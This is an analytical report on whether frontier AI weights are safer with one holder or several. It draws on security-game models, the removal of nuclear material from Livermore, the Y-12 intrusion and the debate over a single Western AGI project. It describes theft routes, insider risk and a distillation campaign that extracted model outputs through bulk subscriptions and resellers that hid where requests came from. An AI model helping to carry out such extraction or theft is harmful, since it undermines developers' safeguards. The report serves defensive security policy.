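Central allocation means that one body decides how much each site receives. It does not require fewer sites. A government that funded security at several companies could allocate centrally without owning any of them.

Companies no longer tend to overspend if the attacker strikes all of them at once, or if a theft would do enough harm to the public. If a theft from either site would cause 10,000 in public harm instead of 100, a central defender would spend 8.5 on each site, well above what either competing company would choose.

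### Break-ins that spread

A company's risk can also depend on other companies because an intruder can move between them. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal introduced a model of this problem, called interdependent security, in 2003. Their main example is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but not those it receives from other airlines, so a bomb can still arrive on a connecting flight.

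In the AI version, suppose a company's weights are worth 100 to it, and without good defences it has a 20% chance of losing them to a direct attack. Each unprotected partner, such as its cloud provider or another company using that provider, adds an independent 10% chance that an intruder will get in through that partner and steal them. Good defences stop only the direct attack. If all the partners are well protected, good defences are worth 20 to the company. If one partner is unprotected, they are worth only 18, because the company may lose the weights anyway. If nine are unprotected, they are worth 7.7.

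At a price of 15, ten such companies could therefore all be protected or all be unprotected, and in either case no company would gain by changing alone. Protection is worth 16.2 to a company with two unprotected partners but only 14.6 to one with three, so if a government paid seven of the ten to protect themselves, the other three would follow without a subsidy. The government could then stop paying, because protection is worth 20 to each company once all ten have it. Such tipping is less likely if good defences also stop intruders who arrive from partners, since each company then has a reason to protect itself whatever the others do.

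The second intrusion at Fireworks AI took an indirect route of this kind, but one case does not show how often intruders use it.

### A protected hub

If one designer decides both how sites connect and which to guard, the best plan is sometimes to connect every site to one strongly protected hub. Sanjeev Goyal and Adrien Vigier showed this in 2014 for attacks that spread from site to site. In 2013, Marcin Dziubiński and Goyal studied a related problem in which an attacker destroys sites to break up a network.

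Suppose a network has nine sites, and each group of sites that can still reach one another is worth the square of its size. The intact network is worth 81. An attacker can destroy any two unprotected sites.

| Network | Links | Value after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hub and eight others, hub unprotected | 8 | 7 |
| Ring, no protection | 9 | 25 |
| Every site linked to every other, no protection | 36 | 49 |
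| Hub and eight others, hub protected | 8 | 49 |

Protecting the hub does as much good as adding 28 links, so it is the better choice if protection is reliable and costs less than those links. Otherwise, adding links is better. This is close to Dziubiński and Goyal's general finding. Goyal and Vigier's result favouring a hub also depends on how attacks and defences work, how value grows with size and how the two sides' resources compare. Under other conditions, several hubs or separate networks do better.

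A hub protects weights from theft only if no other site holds them. Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of entering each of eight outer sites, and so an 83% chance of entering at least one. If only the hub holds the weights, and an intruder who gets into an outer site has a 5% chance of then breaking into the hub, theft succeeds about 4% of the time. If every outer site also holds a copy, theft succeeds at least 83% of the time, however well the hub is defended.

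Separate owners may fail to pay for protecting a hub, even when protecting it would benefit them all. If protection costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of nine owners, no owner will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 90.

### Standards, liability and subsidies

None of these problems necessarily requires a merger. A government could instead change what each holder pays for, or what it has to do.

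The most direct method is to make a company pay for the harm it causes. Varian shows that, under the sum rule, the fine should equal the loss to everyone else and fall on the participant that can reduce the risk most cheaply. A company that expected to pay for a $100 billion loss would choose the planner's defences. But no company can pay more than it has. If the most it can lose is $20 billion, it will spend $104 million under the exponential form and accept five times the planner's risk. Courts would also have to learn of the theft. If only one in ten came to light, the fine would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

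Automatic liability has a further problem under the minimum rule, because security depends on everyone's effort and a company that receives full compensation for a failure has no reason to make any. Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of care and only those who fall short of it pay. In the earlier example, if the court required an effort of 2.5, company B would raise its effort from 1.4 to meet it, because otherwise it would owe A for a loss worth 20. Other outcomes remain possible in theory, but each company can tell from the legal standard what to expect of the others.

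A technical standard such as the one for SL5 could define that level of care. Inspectors can check walls, chips and vetting before any theft occurs, so enforcement does not depend on discovering one.

A subsidy has to be very large to bring a holder's risk down to the level the planner would accept. If the government pays half the cost of security, the holder in the first example cuts its risk from 1.4% to 0.7%, which is still 50 times that level. When society loses 100 times as much as the holder, the government would have to pay 99% of the cost to close the whole gap. The same share applies under the ratio form.

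Whether a standard is better than a merger again depends on the breach function. In the five-company example, requiring the planner's defences at every site cuts the chance of any theft to 0.07%, compared with 0.29% if the companies merge into one site but choose their own budget. The standard costs $638 million and the merged site costs $84 million. That difference is small compared with a possible loss of $100 billion.

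Under the ratio form, with $10 million of attack effort at each site, a merged company with one site would spend $214 million and accept a 4.5% risk of theft. A standard that limited each of five separate sites to a 1% risk would cost almost $5 billion in total and leave a 4.9% chance of at least one theft. Merging would be about as safe and far cheaper, unless the merged site attracted a bigger attack.

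A standard that expensive might also reduce the number of holders. Each company would have to spend $990 million to protect weights whose loss would cost it $1 billion, and some would probably stop building frontier models or sell to a richer rival.

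## A consolidation that was carried out: weapons-usable nuclear material

An owner of several sites who faces a more expensive security standard can pay to meet it at every site or close some of them. The American government had this choice in the 2000s with its plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials needed to make nuclear weapons. In 2005 the Department of Energy (DOE) began requiring its most sensitive sites to be able to defeat a larger terrorist attack than before. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, counted nine laboratories and production plants with weapons-grade material. The National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2008), which runs the weapons programme within DOE, complained that there was too much material at too many sites.

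DOE's strictest rules apply to two categories of nuclear material. According to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Nuclear Security* (2009), Category I is weapons-grade material in specified forms and quantities, and Category II is a smaller amount that someone could plausibly combine with other such amounts to reach Category I.

### Emptying Sandia and Livermore

In October 2006 Congress told DOE to consolidate this material as far as practicable. The law's ultimate goal was to remove both categories from the national security laboratories by March 2012, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material at Lawrence Livermore* (2012). Sandia, in New Mexico, finished first, in February 2008, as reported in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Most sensitive nuclear material removed from Sandia* (2008). NNSA announced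 that Sandia had finished seven months ahead of schedule and that the agency aimed to have five sites left by 2012.

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California was a harder case. It had about a ton of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and about seven million people lived within 50 miles. The first shipment went to Los Alamos (NNSA, 2006), another laboratory that earlier plans would have emptied by 2022. Most of the rest went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and other shipments went to Y-12 in Tennessee, the Pantex plant, and sites in Nevada and Idaho. Livermore staff had to process about 1,700 items before shipping them (Riley, 2013, *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*).

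NNSA announced the end of the project on 21 September 2012. The project reduced the number of sites but did not create one central store. In 2013 Los Alamos still had Category I and II facilities, and Livermore's scientists were using them, along with others in Nevada and Idaho, for work they could no longer do at Livermore.

GAO attributes the decision to the risks of theft and sabotage in a crowded area. But Plaue (2012), a federal safety board's representative at the site, thought the main motive was to reduce the cost of security (*LLNL Activity Report for Week Ending September 21, 2012*).

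### What the move cost and saved

Livermore estimated that removal would cost $41.3 million over five years, before inflation and contingencies. It also expected to pay about $15.2 million in bonuses to guards who stayed until the end. NNSA expected to save about $30 million a year on security afterwards. If the bonuses came on top of the removal estimate, the savings would cover both in less than two years.

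This calculation leaves out any extra spending at the sites that received the material, and the $30 million was a forecast. CBS News' *High-Security Nuclear Weapons Material Leaves Livermore Lab* reports a later NNSA figure of about $40 million without stating the period it covers. The forecast is still useful evidence of the cost of keeping one more site at the top grade, because Livermore stayed open and kept guarding smaller amounts. Y-12's planned security spending of about $150 million for the 2012 fiscal year is not directly comparable, because it covered a whole production plant.

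Large savings could not begin until nearly all the material was gone. Livermore planned to ship 90% of its inventory by March 2011 and needed another 18 months for the rest, which was the hardest to process. If that remaining 10% was measured by weight, it came to roughly 100 kilograms. That was still enough for several bombs, at about 25 kilograms of enriched uranium or 8 of plutonium per weapon, the amounts given in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What the data shows*.

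### Risks during the move

A site that is about to lose its material can become easier to rob. DOE held Livermore to its older, less demanding 2003 security standard and suspended the planned upgrades, and NNSA spent the money on removing the material instead. Some highly experienced employees left after learning that the material would be removed. In April 2008 DOE inspectors gave the guard force the lowest possible rating, partly because of its performance against mock attackers. The federal office at the site had rated all of Livermore's security satisfactory about six months earlier. GAO also reports poor training and a distracting change of contractor, so the planned removal was not the only cause.

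Removing the material also meant moving it by road, in more than 250 packages. DOE considered relaxing the packaging and shipping rules to speed up the work but decided this would add unacceptable risks.

Suppose thieves have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of robbing a site, and moving its material to other sites takes 50 convoys, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing its load. The convoys add a risk of 0.25%, which the owner offsets after two and a half years without the risk of robbery at the old site, provided that the receiving sites become no easier to rob.

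### Fewer countries with material

Several countries gave up their weapons-usable nuclear material, although no authority could order them to. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index* counted 32 countries with at least one kilogram of such material in its first edition, in 2012, and 25 in its 2014 edition. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (2014) names seven that had eliminated or greatly reduced their stocks: Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam.

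Progress then slowed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2023 NTI Index EI Methodology* gives a count of 22 countries, as does the latest index, from September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, only two countries have eliminated their material since 2016.

The count is of countries, not sites, and some of the remaining stocks are growing. France has added 32,900 kilograms of civil plutonium since 2020. Russia and the United States together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026) finds that security conditions are deteriorating in both. The American score fell by a record 10 points, mainly because the nuclear regulator lost some of its independence. The scores largely reflect laws, oversight and cooperation, so they do not show that any particular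 building has become easier to enter. But when fewer governments hold the material, its security depends more on how well each of them oversees it.

### Bunn's model of nuclear theft

The best-known calculation behind such policies is in Bunn's (2006) *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*. In his example, two capable groups each have a 30% chance per year of trying to get a weapon or the material for one, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt takes one of four routes.

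| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The group therefore obtains material in 20% of attempts. It then has a 40% chance of producing a working bomb and, if it does, a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it, so 5.6% of attempts end in a nuclear explosion. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly probability of an explosion is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the probability over ten years is 29%. If an explosion costs $4 trillion, the expected loss is $1.17 trillion per decade.

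The number of sites does not appear in the formula. Some earlier models gave every site a fixed chance of theft, so total risk rose in proportion to the number of sites. Bunn argues that thieves are more likely to choose the sites with the weakest security, and more likely to succeed there. Both the number and the quality of sites therefore affect the chance that a theft succeeds. If each site has an independent 2% chance of being weak enough to rob, the chance that at least one is weak enough is 87% with 100 sites and 18% with ten. Bunn adds that an owner with fewer sites can secure each one better for less money.

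The amount at each site matters much less. In Bunn's view, a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is only slightly riskier than one with enough for ten. To a thief who wants one bomb, each site is like a full copy of the same model, so the case for merging sites is much stronger than if losses were additive.

But closing the best-guarded sites would leave the easiest targets in place. When Bunn was writing, some research reactors with highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence for security. Removing the material from one of those reactors would probably have reduced the risk of theft more than removing it from a well-guarded laboratory.

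Bunn also compares two policies. If better security at sites halved the success rate of both kinds of theft, cut success on the black market by 40% and discouraged a fifth of attempts, the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to 14%. By his formula, a counterterrorism campaign that removed a fifth of the groups and made the rest 40% less likely to succeed would do about as well, lowering the risk to 15%. Bunn reports 9.4% for the campaign because he starts from the yearly probability of 3.4%, where the formula calls for the 5.6% chance per attempt.

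Bunn says that the inputs are uncertain. A reply on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) put the probability ten times lower, because the material is hard to get. If attempts were a tenth as frequent, the ten-year risk would be 3.4%, and better security would cut it to 1.5%. The relative benefit would hardly change, but the halving of theft is assumed and not based on measurements of what guards and fences achieve.

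### The intrusion at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, one of the sites that received Livermore's material, has a central store for highly enriched uranium, completed in 2008. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences, defaced the store's exterior and beat on its wall with a hammer. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes failures at almost every stage of the response.

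The alarms worked, but a fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Y-12 did not class cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the protesters even though they were in the picture. Guards who noticed the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive saw the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

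Some of these failures had to do with money. During construction, NNSA had dropped plans for an extra barrier around the store. Some officials said this was for budget reasons, though another thought the building was strong enough without it. After NNSA told the site to plan for less funding, the guard contractor ended nightly interior patrols. New spending also caused problems, because the maintenance workers installing an $85 million security upgrade fell behind on repairs to existing equipment. One contractor ran the alarms and cameras and another ran the guards. Federal officials believed they could not intervene as long as the site had temporary substitutes for broken equipment.

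The inspector general concluded that confidence in Y-12's security had been unjustified. Problems continued after the intrusion. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector found a copy of a guards' test in a patrol vehicle the day before the guards were to take it. Project On Government Oversight's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes a later audit as finding that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on its physical security system without meeting NNSA's demand to integrate it.

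The intrusion shows that a site's budget can be a poor measure of its protection, which matters for every breach function based on spending. It does not prove that thieves could have taken uranium, because the protesters never got inside the store. It also does not show that smaller sites are better run, given Livermore's results in 2008.

In the earlier exponential example, a defender with $40 million did better with one site than with two. If only half the money produced working protection, one site and two would do equally well, and if less than half did, two sites would be better.

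Y-12's layers of defence also failed together. If four independent layers each stop half of all attacks, 6.3% of attacks get through. If there is also a 20% chance that bad management has left only one layer working, 15% get through. Adding four more layers, to match the eight RAND wants at SL5, would lower this only to 10%, because the same management could neglect those too.

### How weights differ

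After the last Category I package left Livermore, nobody could steal that material there. By contrast, copying weights to a safer site does not reduce the risk of theft at the old site until the company erases every copy there. Proving that no other copy of a file exists is also much harder than accounting for plutonium, which an inspector can weigh.

An inventory can also reveal that nuclear material has been stolen, whereas a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. This advantage depends on good records. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that India, Israel and North Korea do not require nuclear facilities to keep inventory records, and Bunn warns that an insider at a busy processing plant could take small amounts unnoticed. Police can also recover stolen material and return it to a vault. By 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency had documented 18 confirmed seizures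 of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium. These cases gave defenders some evidence about how thefts happen, and no similar record exists for weights.

A thief needs several kilograms of material to make a bomb, so spreading it in smaller amounts can be a defence. Livermore now divides its remaining material among six areas with strict limits, and a committee checks every proposed transfer. Part of a model may be useful to a thief, as RAND warned, so shares of an encryption key are closer to small amounts of nuclear material than pieces of the weights are.

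Nuclear thieves also have more left to do after the theft. In Bunn's example, 72% of successful thefts do not lead to an explosion. A state that steals weights and already has suitable computers faces fewer obstacles, so a defender of weights has less reason to count on stopping the thief later.

Authority may be the most important difference. Congress set the goal for Livermore, and DOE owned both the laboratory and the sites that received its material, yet the move took almost six years. An AI company that reduces the number of copies of its own weights is in a similar position and can probably move much faster. Merging several companies is more like the international effort, which needed each government's consent and has stalled at 22 countries.

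Despite these differences, Livermore's experience suggests that a company closing a data centre should keep guarding it fully until the last copy of the weights is gone. Consolidation will not remove the danger from employees, and a merged site may give more of them access to the weights. Insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026).

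At both Livermore and Y-12, the people responsible for security had rated it well shortly before it failed. Outside inspectors exposed the failure at Livermore, and three protesters exposed the one at Y-12. A holder that plans to rely on a single site should therefore have independent teams stage mock attacks on it before moving everything there, and keep testing it afterwards.

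## The models applied to frontier weights

A holder of frontier weights can stage mock attacks on its own site, but nobody can run an experiment to test whether the weights would be safer with one AI company or with four, so that comparison has to come from a model. Searches of recent preprints found no model of how many holders would be safest, although a journal may have published one.

The closest paper is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which relates the number of competing laboratories to how fast they develop AI and considers danger from haste rather than theft. If each advance carries a fixed danger, adding laboratories can reduce the share of computing that each devotes to research, but the total risk still rises in the cases with fitted numbers. Kim and colleagues propose security games that take the set of targets as given, and Majumdar and Chavan model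 only one target.

### One Western project or several

The fullest informal treatment is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a December 2024 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They considered what would happen if the West, which for them mostly meant the United States, merged all its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. They guessed that a single project would be a bad idea overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They reached no verdict on theft. They thought a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that rivals would want them more.

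The essay gives no probability of theft, but its claims about security correspond closely to the parameters of the models.

| Claim in the essay | Parameter | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer security systems can fail | Fewer sites or holders, n | One project |
| A single project has more money and closer government help | More defence, d, at each site | One project |
| It provokes more serious attacks | More attack effort, a, or a larger prize, V | Several |
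| It provokes earlier attacks | Less of d in place when the attack comes | Several |
| A very large project has more people and buildings to protect | More routes into each site | Several |
| Government help or cheaper technology could protect several projects | A lower chance of a breach, p, at every holder | Several |

An earlier attack can be much more likely to succeed. Suppose a project plans to build up its defences evenly over two years, until an attack would succeed only 1% of the time. Under the exponential form, if a breach is certain with no defences, an attack after one year would succeed 10% of the time. In the online discussion of the essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project*, a commenter objected that an early thief would get a weaker, less dangerous model. The reply was that strong security might not be in place before the models became dangerous, whether or not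 projects merged.

The same commenter doubted that merging would give attackers more to attack, because with the same total resources, a single project would have one set of software libraries to check instead of three. In the reply's example, the government wants to beat China, so it replaces three laboratories of 100 staff each with one project of 1,000. If each employee has an independent 0.1% chance of helping a thief, and one helper is enough, the chance of a theft rises from 26% to 63%. Requiring two people for any access to the weights would bring the larger project's risk back to 26%. The merged project would therefore need stricter rules to be as secure as the three laboratories.

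Davidson and Hadshar also suspected that a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. The ratio form gives the same result if only China increases its effort in response to the merger. If defence at a site quadruples, an attacker's chance of success falls from 20% to 5.9% if its effort stays the same, but remains 20% if it also quadruples its effort.

A central project risks destruction as well as theft. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises its leaders to plan for military action or sabotage by hostile states as the project nears completion. If four separate projects each had an independent 20% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all four would be 0.16%. A merged project with even a 5.9% chance of being destroyed would be more likely to leave the country with no project at all.

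### The commenters' objections

One commenter made a calculation that the essay left out. If hackers have a 50% chance of success against a central project, they might have a 33% chance against each of three companies, because they would have to divide their resources. The chance of at least one theft is then 70%, so the central project is safer. The ratio form also favors the central project, but by a smaller margin. If an attack that succeeds half the time is split evenly among three equally defended companies, it has a 25% chance of success against each and a 58% chance of at least one success. Neither calculation assumes that the central project would have a larger security budget, which would widen the gap, or face a larger attack, which would narrow it.

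The same commenter pointed out that companies differ in how much they care about security, so the worst of them would be easier to rob than a government project with average security. This matters most if the attacker can strike only one company. Suppose four companies have a 5%, 5%, 10% and 60% chance of being breached, which averages 20%. An attacker who strikes all four gets at least one model 68% of the time, compared with 59% if each company were at 20%. An attacker who can strike only one, and knows which is weakest, succeeds 60% of the time instead of 20%. A common standard that raised the worst company to the level of the others would remove most of this danger without a merger.

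Another commenter thought the essay should have compared the two arrangements by how capable a model is when it is stolen. At any given level of capability, the commenter argued, the incentive to steal should be the same whoever built the model, so better security would make the single project safer. The reply conceded some confusion but held that the merger itself would change China's behaviour. If Washington put all its resources into one project, Beijing might conclude that AGI mattered more than it had thought and try harder to steal it. In the models' terms, the attacker's effort depends on how valuable it believes the target is, and the merger could raise that estimate. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion gave an example of it happening.

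A third commenter expected several projects to be much less secure than one, because the weakest would determine the security of all. The reply was that several projects need only be secure enough, and that the American government could probably bring between two and five of them to RAND's SL4, and perhaps SL5. If each of four projects then had a 1% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 3.9%. Whether this is secure enough depends on the harm a theft would do. If a theft would cost $100 billion, having four projects instead of one would add $2.9 billion to the expected loss.

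A later reply, apparently by Davidson, said that two projects were probably better than one overall, but also better than six. If every project is equally secure, the risk of theft alone favors one project over two. With a 20% risk at each project, the chance of at least one theft is 20% with one project, 36% with two and 74% with six. Going from six to two therefore cuts the risk by 38 percentage points, while going from two to one cuts it by only another 16. If a second project provides most of the protection against concentrated power, two is a reasonable compromise.

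### Models that partly replace one another

Frontier models from different companies can do many of the same things, but they are not identical. Stealing a second company's weights therefore gives an attacker something more, but usually less than the first theft did.

Let V be the loss from the first theft, and let each later theft add a loss of sV. With s = 0 the models are perfect substitutes for the thief, and with s = 1 the losses are additive. The value of s depends on the thief. A terrorist group that wants help with a weapon may need only one capable model, so s is close to zero. A state that wants the best model for programming and the best model for science may have to rob two companies, so s is higher.

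Now suppose there are four holders, and an attack on each has an independent 20% chance of success. Every figure in this calculation is illustrative, because no one has measured any of the inputs. If the attacker strikes all four, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The average number of thefts is 0.8, so on average there are 0.21 thefts beyond the first. The expected loss is

V × (0.59 + 0.21s)

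By comparison, a single holder with one model, also worth V, is safer when s = 0 as long as its chance of a breach is below 59%. If its model is worth twice as much, because the merged project has more computers and researchers, the limit falls to 30%.

A flaw that all the companies share makes separate holders look somewhat better. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw that exposes all four at once, and each company's total risk is still 20%, the chance of at least one theft falls from 59% to 44%, and so does the first limit.

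The number of attacks matters more. An attacker who can mount only one operation succeeds 20% of the time against separate holders, whatever s is. To do better, the single holder has to keep its risk below 20%, or below 10% if its model is worth twice as much. If it uses the same software as the four companies did, with the same 10% chance of a serious flaw, hiring more guards cannot bring its risk below 10%.

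These limits assume that the merged holder keeps one model. If it keeps all four and a single breach exposes them all, a thief gets V × (1 + 3s). The next table gives the highest breach chance at which this kind of merger still reduces the expected loss.

| Value of s | All four attacked | All four attacked, shared flaw | Only one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 44% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 32% | 12.5% |
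| 0.5 | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |

A merger that puts four different models in one vault therefore has to make the vault much safer than a merger that retires three of them would need to. Davidson and Hadshar counted both as centralisation, but a thief who broke into the vault could steal four models after the first kind of merger and only one after the second.

Whether a merged holder could stay below these limits depends on the breach function. Under the ratio form, a company with a 20% risk spends four times as much as its attacker. Four such companies could together spend sixteen times as much as one attacker, which would cut the risk from an attack of the original size to 5.9%. The next table shows how large an attack on a merged holder with one model would have to be, relative to the attack on each separate company, before the merger stopped helping. It sets s = 0 and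 leaves out shared flaws.

| Alternative to the merger | Prize unchanged | Prize doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes all four companies | 23 times as large | 6.7 times as large |
| Attacker strikes one company | 4 times as large | 1.8 times as large |

A state that planned four operations could direct all of them at the merged holder, making the attack four times as large. That is still within both limits in the top row. An attacker with only one operation would need new resources, but not many for a prize twice as large.

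If the attacker instead weighs its gain against its costs, as in the earlier model in which effort responds to the prize, the pooled budget deters it completely until the prize is about 2.6 times as large. Deterrence would fail at a smaller prize if AI made attacks cheaper.

### Security at the companies today

The 20% in the example is not an estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. It cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Developers also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have.

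The differences in companies' public commitments are evidence that their security varies, which strengthens the case for either a common standard or a merger. But these commitments are a poor measure of security, because a company could promise little and guard its weights well, or promise a lot and guard them badly.

If every company is nearly defenceless against a top-priority state operation, cutting the number of companies does little by itself. If each of four companies has a 90% chance of being breached, at least one breach is almost certain, but a single company with the same defences would still have a 90% chance of being breached. Nearly all the benefit of a merger would then have to come from better defences.

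### How closely rivals match

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, AI policy researcher Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models, although some had longer leads in narrow areas. This was an informed judgement made soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and the market has changed since.

A lead measured in months gives a rough value of s. Suppose the best American model is twelve months ahead of a thief and three months ahead of the second-best model. Stealing the second-best model first gains the thief nine months. Stealing the best one afterwards gains three more, so s is about a third. If the thief steals the best model first, the second-best adds only what it does better, and s may be close to zero. Close competition between companies therefore tends to make their models more interchangeable to a thief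 and strengthens the case for fewer holders.

This method treats ability as a single scale, but two models with the same average score may have different strengths. An attacker might also steal a second model to study how its developer solved a particular problem.

### How long a stolen lead lasts

A thief's advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve. The safety report's upper estimate is that these models take twelve months to catch up. If that is right, and a thief benefits equally from each month of the lead, weights stolen on the day of release are worth twice as much as weights stolen six months later. So a defence that only delays a theft still has some value.

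*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives another reason the value might fall. It considers a future in which developers stop increasing their spending on training and instead use far more computing each time a model answers a question. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold each year for a model of a given ability. A model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for $250 million in a year and about $63 million in two. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which would be most of the total cost at the scale of today's leading services.

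That argument is strongest for a thief who wants to run a commercial service. It is weaker for one who wants only a few dangerous answers, which might not take much computing, or who cannot get the chips to train a model at any price. The open-weight estimate and the training costs both concern the value of one model over time, so they give no reason to prefer one holder or several unless a merger changes the pace of progress. Davidson and Hadshar thought a merged project might be sped up by pooled computers and slowed down by bureaucracy. Several commenters expected it to be slower, in which case the prize might not grow at all.

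### Distillation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had carried out large-scale distillation, the training of rival models on a better model's answers (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

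The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. The agencies said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, not a supplement to it. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained this way.

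The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Either the dates are wrong or some of the data went into later models. The advisory doesn't estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

Suppose distillation already gives a rival half of what it would gain from a theft. A theft then adds only V/2, whether there is one holder or four, so the limits in the four-holder example do not change. However, the attacker has less incentive and puts in less effort. In the earlier example of a single copy with a defence budget of 36, halving the prize from 100 to 50 cuts the chance of a breach from 40% to 15%.

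The size of the reduction depends on who the thief is. Companies train their public services to refuse dangerous requests, so a model distilled from ordinary answers may lack the abilities a terrorist would want from stolen weights. Brundage noted that R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expected attackers would sometimes still want the weights themselves, for instance when they needed the model as it was before its developer refined it.

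The advisory also bears on s. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies tried to take the best features of each American model, and DeepSeek drew on models from four American developers. This suggests that the models are not perfect substitutes, since using several would otherwise seem wasteful. It does not show that a state would pay for four thefts, because an extra subscription is cheap compared with an extra burglary, and using several services also makes a campaign harder to detect.

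Spreading requests among providers works because each provider sees only part of the traffic. A single holder would see more, an argument for merging that Davidson and Hadshar did not make. The agencies recommended the less drastic step of having model companies, cloud platforms and resellers share what they detect.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes other countermeasures to distillation. A provider can vary its answers, show less of the model's reasoning, or send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. If these methods work, a company that uses them should expect more interest in its weights, because theft becomes more attractive by comparison. But they may not work, and Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that an earlier American plan against distillation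 would frighten Chinese laboratories.

### Can anyone protect weights from a determined state?

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that AI companies cannot stop sophisticated states from stealing their systems, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts much of their case. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, and the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about a billion dollars. A company that tightened security alone might lose researchers to a nearby competitor. Brundage also thinks that protecting most research secrets, which one employee can pass on in a sentence or two, would be too burdensome.

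He argues that weights are different because the file is very large and almost nobody needs to handle it directly. Customers and most researchers need only the model's answers. A data centre could therefore let ordinary questions and answers through, inspect anything unusual, and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights.

Brundage gives two precedents for keeping something both safe and usable. Nuclear weapons have to be ready for use, yet nobody has stolen one and set it off in an American city. The private keys that underpin secure websites are worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely protect them while billions of people rely on them. Neither precedent is very close to frontier weights, because a nuclear weapon sits unused almost all the time and a key is small enough to stay inside one specialised device, whereas a frontier model has to run on many chips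 at once. Brundage acknowledges that confidential computing, which is meant to protect data inside the chip during use, could not yet handle full-sized models when he wrote.

His goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. If the thief is able to recreate the model, this goal gets easier to meet as training costs fall. Spending $1 billion to steal a model makes little sense if the thief could match it for $250 million a year later, unless having it a year earlier is worth the extra $750 million.

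*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research, makes the opposing case. Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, while a top state would attack them hard enough to make SL5 necessary. He expected that thefts had already happened. RAND's interim report had suggested that the research for SL5 might take five years. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, putting any company that paid at a disadvantage to those that did not.

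His best example is the F-35 fighter. China stole a large part of its designs, although the American government had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property and had strong reason to protect it. The attackers went after less secure contractors and used them to reach others. This counts against the idea that a merger turns four targets into one, because the F-35 was a single programme with many suppliers, each of them a possible way in.

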